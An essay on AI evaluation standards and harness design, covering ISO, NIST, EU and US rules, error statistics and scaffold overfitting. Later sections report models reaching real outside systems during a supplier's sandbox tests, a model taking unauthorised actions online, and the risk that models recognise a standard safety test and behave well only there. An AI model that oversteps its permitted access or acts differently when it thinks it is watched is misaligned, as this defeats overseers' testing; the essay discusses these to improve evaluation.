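SC 42's publications define terms and general methods. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) is a vocabulary. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers how to measure the performance of classifiers, systems such as spam filters that sort items into categories. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) explains how to apply established software-testing practices to AI. Two testers could follow all three and still give the same language model different prompts or scaffolds.

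Auditors can certify a company against another of the committee's standards, ISO/IEC 42001. The standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a certificate is not evidence that a model passed any particular test.

In 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Once the Commission formally cites a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The original deadline was April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, only reached public enquiry that October. The programme of the organisations' joint AI committee, JTC 21, also includes methods for evaluating the accuracy of language and computer vision systems, which could standardise parts of the test procedure.

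### NIST's guidance on benchmark tests

NIST's most relevant document is AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary and written mainly for the technical staff who carry out evaluations. It covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

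The draft quickly influenced other governments. In July, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, under its new name, published guidance that builds on it: *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). The network has ten members, including the EU, and its guidance still linked to the January draft of AI 800-2. It contains a detailed list of what evaluators should keep:

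| What to record | What another team can check |
|---|---|
| Model version, host and known details of how the host runs it | Whether two tests used the same model in the same form |
| The code's commit hash, which identifies its exact version | Whether the harness or benchmark changed between tests |
| Prompt templates, temperature, reasoning effort and scoring settings | Whether the procedures match |
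| Full logs of the model under test and of any judge model | Whether the marks are right |
| The purpose of each run | Whether a score came from debugging or from the final test |
| Every setting tried, including those discarded, and the reasons | How hard the tester searched for a good result |

The validators for the shared result formats can't detect whether a developer has published only its best run, but an honest record of the settings it discarded would show this.

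According to the network, evaluators who compare models should always score answers by the same rules, but may use different prompts to find the most that each model can do. In their joint tests of Llama 3.1, the institutes differed in both how they generated answers and how they scored them.

When evaluators tune a prompt, the guidance suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions back for the final test. For GPQA-Diamond, with its 198 questions, a quarter is about 50. If a model answers 75% correctly, the standard error is then

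$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{50}} \approx 6.1 \text{ points},$$

compared with 3.1 points for the full set. The tester avoids a score that tuning has inflated but gets a much noisier one. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions usually matters more.

The guidance recommends harnesses such as Inspect and Moonshot because they reduce coding mistakes and make tests easier to repeat, but it doesn't require either one. It doesn't cover tests of agents, safeguards or how a model tends to behave, which together make up much of safety testing. For scaffolds and sandboxes, it refers readers to AI 800-2 and to work by METR and others.

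NIST has also published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmark results. It applies a family of statistical models to scores from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and finds that in many cases these statistical models measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Its advice is about analysing scores and can't correct for differences in prompts or hosts.

### Custom tests and hidden tests

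Some of NIST's other work focuses less on comparing scores. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces AI 200-2, a draft on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital and a bank could both follow the method and produce assessments with no questions in common. These assessments would suit each organisation well but would not help anyone rank the models they tested.

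A further draft, SP 2400-801, covers uplift, or how much an AI system improves what a person can do. NIST opened it for comment on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with a deadline of 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an executive order that now requires federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

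NIST also runs tests itself. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation would grade models on exclusive data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme starts with models that handle images and text, and keeps the test data from developers so they cannot train on it. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry benchmark with NIST, argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own hidden tests.

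NIST runs every model itself, so it can make the scores comparable without agreement on a common harness. However, outsiders can't reproduce the scores without the hidden data.

### Standards for agents

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, which has since been renamed, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that agents that can't work together could lead to a fragmented market and slow adoption. The initiative has three pillars:

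- helping industry develop agent standards, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies;
- supporting open-source agent protocols that their own communities develop and maintain;
- research on agent security and identity.

Under the first pillar, NIST holds technical meetings and analyses gaps in existing standards. It promised research, guidelines and other deliverables, and began by asking the public about agent security and identity. It does not plan to write a protocol to compete with MCP or A2A.

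Replies to NIST's request for information on securing AI agents included several requests for common tests. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Google asked for benchmarks specific to agents, and researchers at Princeton asked for protocols to evaluate reliability. The Princeton group argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. Even if an agent never failed, establishing the lower figure with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent runs, and the higher figure about 300,000. Most agent benchmarks have a few hundred tasks, so a reliability standard would need a different kind of test.

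NIST's later publications on agents include a blog series on identity and authorisation, whose second part, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in October. NIST and two security agencies also issued ten voluntary practices for handling agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented these as progress on the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which predates the initiative. The posts and practices may improve security, but they do not specify how agents exchange messages.

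The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which write standards for the web and the internet, could also turn agent protocols into formal standards. MCP already uses OAuth, an IETF standard that lets a program act on a user's behalf without the user's password.

W3C's work on agents began in community groups, which anyone can join. One formed in 2025 to develop agent protocols. Another drafted WebMCP, an interface that lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. A community group's report is not a W3C standard, and a formal working group would have to develop it into one.

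Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless its authors update it. The Agent Name Service began as an Internet-Draft in 2025. A company can truthfully say it has submitted an agent protocol to the IETF even if nobody else there supports it.

W3C normally expects at least two independent implementations of each feature before it finalises a standard, and the IETF requires two that work together before it grants its highest status. With a similar rule, HLA's developers might have discovered earlier that their run-time infrastructures couldn't communicate.

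### Evaluation duties in European law

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. It does not identify these protocols or tools, and the Commission's 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC for standards concerned high-risk systems, not general-purpose models.

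Until a suitable European standard exists, providers can use the code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code, and companies choose whether to sign it. Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The code describes reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. It does not specify how many reruns to do, who should do them or how much variation to accept.

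Signatories must also use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include adapting the scaffold and tools to the model. The elicitation should match both the resources of likely attackers and the way people will use the product. This makes sense for finding dangerous capabilities, but two companies can follow the code with different scaffolds, so their results could each be reproducible without being comparable.

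The code gives regulators some raw evidence. A signatory's report to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, such as trajectories, from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show a test's format, but they could easily miss occasional faults. If an agent cheated in 5% of its attempts, five random trajectories would include no cheating about 77% of the time ($0.95^5$).

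### State and city laws in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and take account of national and international standards. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. As passed in 2025, the law does not require an audit or set a test procedure, so a developer could comply by describing a private harness that nobody else can run.

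New York City law requires employers who use automated tools to select job candidates to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. City rules specify the main calculation, the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8.

The city could prescribe this formula because auditors only have to count outcomes, not choose a prompt or scaffold. Even so, two auditors with different sets of applicants can get different ratios for the same tool. A law on dangerous capabilities would have to settle far more choices to be equally precise.

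### What each document fixes

| Document | What it fixes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | Published 2022 |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Procedure for measuring classifiers | Published 2022 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | General testing process | Published 2025 |
| JTC 21 standards for the AI Act | Requirements and some test methods | In development since 2023 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Recommended procedure and reporting | Draft, January 2026, voluntary |
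| NIST AI 200-2 | Method for designing a custom procedure | Draft, August 2026, voluntary |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Recommended practices for uplift tests | Draft, November 2026, voluntary |
| The network's guidance | Recommended procedure and records | Published July 2026, voluntary |
| WebMCP at W3C | Interface | Community group draft, no formal standing |
| Agent proposals at the IETF | Interfaces | Individual drafts, no formal standing |
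| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duty to evaluate | In force, binding |
| EU code of practice | Principles for evaluation and some records | Published July 2025, voluntary to sign |
| California's 2025 act | Duty to disclose | In force, binding |

### Whether official standards would come too early

When a law refers to good evaluation practice, someone has to define it. At present a developer can choose its own reading of "standardised protocols", and a regulator who disagrees has no agreed text to rely on. Buyers and insurers have the same problem. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) argues that evaluation results increasingly affect certification, legal compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to address tests used for these purposes.

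Official bodies also consult people who don't write harnesses. Civil rights and civil society groups commented on NIST's draft guidance, and the National Fair Housing Alliance welcomed its aim of improving validity and reproducibility in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Anyone can also suggest a change to an open-source harness, but its maintainers have no duty to consult the people affected by the tested systems.

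The main objection to a formal standard is that it could lock in immature methods. NIST's own statements lend this some support. When NIST announced AI 800-2, it described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge", and in its outline for a testing standard it asked readers to point out anything "not ready for standardization". NIST went further in an undated draft on AI measurement, doubting that any single method could meaningfully measure all of AI.

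Benchmarks can also lose their value before a standard is finished. A committee that started a three-year project around SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI released it in August 2024 would publish in 2027, but OpenAI has already abandoned the benchmark.

This argument is strong against putting a particular benchmark or prompt into a formal standard, but much weaker against standardising vocabulary and records. NIST calls the search for a model's best performance "performance optimisation", while the network calls it "capability elicitation", and researchers still use "harness" for two different things. Settling on one term would not commit anyone to a poor test. Requiring testers to record the host and the token limit would not either, since they will have to choose both for as long as they reach models through hosts.

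Standards bodies can also publish procedures in a less final form. SC 42 issues some documents as technical specifications (the "TS" in their names), which need less agreement than a full standard and come up for review after three years. A committee could follow the IETF's example and approve a test procedure only after two independent teams have followed it and obtained the same score within a stated error.

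A provisional text can still become hard to change once a law relies on it. If following a European standard earns a company the presumption that it complies with the law, the company takes a legal risk by switching to a better test before the standard includes it. Regulators could reduce that risk by accepting another method when a developer shows that it finds at least the same problems. They would need staff who can judge such claims, and the developer's scores would not be directly comparable with those of companies that followed the standard.

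## What one common harness would gain and lose

If every tester used one evaluation harness with the same settings, scores would be easier to compare and check, but every score would contain that harness's mistakes. How much those mistakes matter depends on whether a reader wants one model's score or the difference between two models' scores. A common scaffold would add another problem, because developers can train a model to suit it.

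### What testers would gain

A common harness would prevent discrepancies like the one in LLaMA 65B's MMLU score, which was 64% in one program and 49% in another. Benchmark authors would write only one adapter, and a team repeating a test would not have to learn a new tool. Auditing would also improve. If reviewers have 1,000 hours a year to look for faults, they can spend 200 on each of five harnesses or all 1,000 on a common one, where every fix helps every user.

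Testers would also have to agree on a version. Liu and Han cite a study in which popular scaffolds had more than two releases a day. Testers may lose little by keeping an old version, since in the same study 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain for a fixed model and nearly doubled its token use.

### The error in one model's score

Suppose a harness consistently scores a model too high or too low, perhaps because of a faulty scorer or a missing tool. Across the harnesses a tester might choose, this error has a standard deviation of 4 points, and each run adds a random error of 2 points. (All these numbers are invented.) Repeating the test on one harness reduces only the random error. After four runs, the total is

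$$\sqrt{4^2 + \frac{2^2}{4}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}.$$

If the tester instead runs the model once on each of four independent harnesses, averaging reduces both errors:

$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2 + 2^2}{4}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

Real harnesses probably share some errors, because their developers copy prompts from each other and use the same faulty benchmark tests. If the errors of any two harnesses have a correlation of $\rho$, the total is

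$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2(1+3\rho)}{4} + \frac{2^2}{4}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, this is about 3.3 points. Adding more harnesses could never bring it below 2.8.

Averaging scores across harnesses only makes sense if the harnesses are meant to measure the same thing. If one harness allows three attempts at a task and another allows one, the average of their scores doesn't measure success under either rule.

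Separate harnesses can also reveal faults when their scores differ. The three government institutes that tested Llama 3.1 found their answer-extraction problem on GSM8K because one score was too low. If all three had used the same faulty code, they might have got the same wrong score.

### The error in a comparison

When testers compare two models on the same harness, part of the harness's error cancels. If a short time limit lowers both models' scores by 3 points, the gap between them stays the same. Error from the interaction between harness and model does not cancel, because it affects each model differently.

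Suppose the example's 4-point harness error combines a 3.5-point error common to all models with a 2-point error specific to each model ($3.5^2 + 2^2 \approx 4^2$), and that each model gets four runs.

| How testers run the two models | Error in the difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Each model on a different harness | 5.8 |
| Both models on one harness | 3.2 |
| Both models on the same four independent harnesses, once on each | 2.0 |

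A common harness therefore removes much of the error that arises when each developer uses its own. Running both models on several harnesses reduces the error further, but only because of the interaction. Without it, one harness would do as well as four, with an error of 1.4 points in both of the last two rows.

How much a scaffold helps can depend on the model. Liu and Han cite a preregistered comparison on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, that found a significant interaction between scaffold and model. This interaction can be hard to detect. Liu and Han estimate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference between scaffolds only about half the time. Even with 445 tasks, it would detect a 5-point difference only four times in five.

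Zhang and colleagues accept a common scaffold as a valid way to compare models, provided that readers treat the ranking as true only for that scaffold. They object to making it the only method, because any standard scaffold contains design choices that suit some models better than others. They propose instead testing every model in several scaffolds and reporting how often the ranking changes.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

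The benefit of several harnesses depends on how independent their errors are. The same issue arises in N-version programming, a software engineering method in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. The system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Once every program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

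Six programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened in only about 126 cases if the programs had failed independently.

Some students made the same mistake without consulting each other. You can check whether three points lie on a straight line by seeing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The shared faults occurred at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

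Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and three of his former students disputed the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the programming process was casual, the testing was inadequate and the program was too small. The critics also pointed to a six-program experiment at UCLA that found few identical faults.

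Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left programmers less room to differ.

Their best evidence is a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which they report also ruled out independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes that work, by a team that included Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly. But *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Vouk and Lyu, another of the original critics, later described the correlation of faults as still debatable.

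According to Knight and Leveson's reply, a single program in their experiment failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed on about one. By analogy, testers can expect several harnesses to be more reliable than one, but less reliable than they would be if their errors were independent.

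The analogy is loose, because the students wrote one small program and could not discuss it, whereas harness developers can read each other's code, which could make their errors more alike. Harness errors are also easier to study than failures in life-critical software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that failures are independent when they must be extremely rare, but a harness error of several points is large enough to measure by running the same models on several harnesses.

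Writing a second version of a program now takes less work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have led people to experiment again with writing many versions of the same program. A tester could use a coding model to write a second scorer from a benchmark's rules. But if the same model wrote the first scorer, it might misread the rules the same way both times.

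### Training a model for one scaffold

One scaffold already dominates the training data for open software-repair models. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) point out in *DCAS* that four major training datasets all came from agents running in OpenHands. They tested four fine-tuned models and their base models on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds.

The 29-point loss that Liu and Han cite is the difference between the Nebius model's scores in OpenHands (49.7%) and mini-SWE-agent (20.4%). The table compares the Nebius model and SWE-Lego, both trained on OpenHands recordings, with their base models.

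| Scaffold | Nebius base | Nebius | Gain (points) | SWE-Lego base | SWE-Lego | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25.2% | 49.7% | +24.5 | 29.0% | 52.6% | +23.6 |
| Claude Code | 26.8% | 46.0% | +19.2 | 23.2% | 44.2% | +21.0 |
| OpenCode | 27.6% | 35.8% | +8.2 | 18.4% | 8.4% | −10.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0% | 20.4% | +6.4 | 8.0% | 37.6% | +29.6 |

Training accounts for only part of the 29 points, because the Nebius base model also does much worse in mini-SWE-agent. The gain from training is a better measure, and it falls from 24.5 points in OpenHands to 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. But SWE-Lego gained more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, so the benefit of training on one scaffold can carry over to another. SWE-Lego scored very low in OpenCode mainly because OpenCode couldn't read the format of most of its tool calls.

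Thangarajah and colleagues took the OpenHands scores for both fine-tuned models from published figures but ran the tests in the other scaffolds themselves. Other differences in set-up could therefore also account for some of the gap.

They attribute much of the gap to planning habits that models learn from a scaffold. Asking the Nebius model to write a plan first raised its scores in Claude Code and OpenCode by only about 2 points, so the lack of a plan explains little of the loss by itself. Training on varied formats did not solve the problem either. A third model trained that way scored about 51% in both OpenHands and Claude Code but 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

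*CoTrace* (2026) describes a model that performed worse in an unfamiliar scaffold after fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repair tasks, the fine-tuned model solved 24.7% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, 10 points less than its base model. In a scaffold developed alongside the fine-tuned model, it solved 35.0%. Much of the difference probably came from unfinished attempts, because the number that ended without a repair fell from 155 to 64.

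How well a model works in an unfamiliar scaffold depends partly on how it was trained. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on recordings produced valid submissions in 17.7% of attempts in an unfamiliar scaffold, while the same model trained with the paper's own method reached 83.9%. A new scaffold can also improve a model's results. In *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the paper's assistant model solved 59.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts with a simple scaffold, and 73.9% with ZeroClaw.

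Most of this evidence concerns fairly small open models, and leading models may adapt better. But if public rankings used a common scaffold, developers would have good reason to train for it. Some of the resulting score gains might disappear when customers used the model in another scaffold.

### Recognising the standard test

A model might also learn to recognise a common harness. If every safety test used the same opening instructions, tool names and folder layout, a model could behave well whenever it saw them and differently elsewhere.

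In the international network's tests, some agents seemed to recognise that they were in a simulation. This is only weak evidence that agents can recognise a harness, because these agents may have noticed unrealistic tasks or data instead.

Testers could check whether a model recognises the standard test by running the same tasks in the standard set-up and in several versions with different wording and tool names. If the model takes a harmful action in 2% of standard runs but in about 6% of runs in every altered version, it may be recognising the test. If the rate rises in only one version, that version's prompt or tools are the more likely cause.

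### One supplier and four developers

AI developers already share some test infrastructure through outside suppliers such as Irregular, which runs cybersecurity evaluations. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that their models had gained access to real outside systems during Irregular's tests. Irregular has confirmed that all these breaches were part of the same issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

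The shared fault was in the test environment, which had live internet access that it should not have had. The models were told that it was a simulation or had no internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) reports the supplier's own explanation. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) explains that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July had a different cause.

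That breach prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its earlier test runs, where it found three incidents involving Irregular's environment. Comparing the four developers' results might not have exposed the fault, because all four had used the same supplier.

One advantage of sharing a supplier was that Irregular could warn all the affected developers together, which it says it did in late July. The public found out much more slowly, through separate announcements by the four companies over seven weeks, which made one supplier's fault look like several unrelated ones. Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), and its later account still gave no total (The Record, *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*).

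A common harness would need clear rules about who must report a fault and how quickly. Publishing its code would help outsiders find programming errors, but they could still miss mistakes in how a supplier configured its own machines.

Using several suppliers would limit how far one mistake could spread, though each supplier could still make mistakes of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

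### Publishing two scores

One compromise is to publish a score from a standard scaffold alongside one from the developer's own, much as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra. This invented example shows what readers would learn:

| | Standard scaffold | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 72% |
| Model B | 64% | 68% |

Model B leads in the standard scaffold, while Model A leads when each developer uses its own. A customer who plans to buy the complete product would care more about the second result. But the table can't show whether A's developer built a better scaffold or A works poorly in the standard one.

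Testers could find out by running B in the scaffold made by A's developer. If B scored 75%, the scaffold would be better for both models, and B would still lead. If B scored 62%, the scaffold would mainly suit A. Thangarajah and colleagues have built software that makes such tests possible by redirecting Claude Code's model calls to other companies' models. But translating between formats could put those models at a disadvantage, so testers would have to check the translation first.

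The results in *CoTrace* show why both scores are useful. A reader who saw only the mini-SWE-agent score might conclude that training had simply made the model worse. The score in the model's own scaffold corrects that impression, but it doesn't show how badly the model did elsewhere.

Both tests should use the same tasks, scorer, time limits and number of runs. An outside tester could run them, so the developer could not tune one set-up for months and neglect the other. Publishing both scores together would make it harder to advertise only the higher one.

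Splitting a fixed number of runs between two scaffolds makes each average moderately less precise. With a random error of 2 points per run, four runs in each scaffold would give each average a random error of 1.0 points, compared with 0.7 for eight runs in one scaffold.

Two scores from a common harness would still rely on the same scorer, so a marking fault could affect both. A second scorer, written independently, could check the saved outputs without running the models again. It would not detect a fault in a shared sandbox, such as unintended internet access, so testers would have to check the sandbox before running the models.
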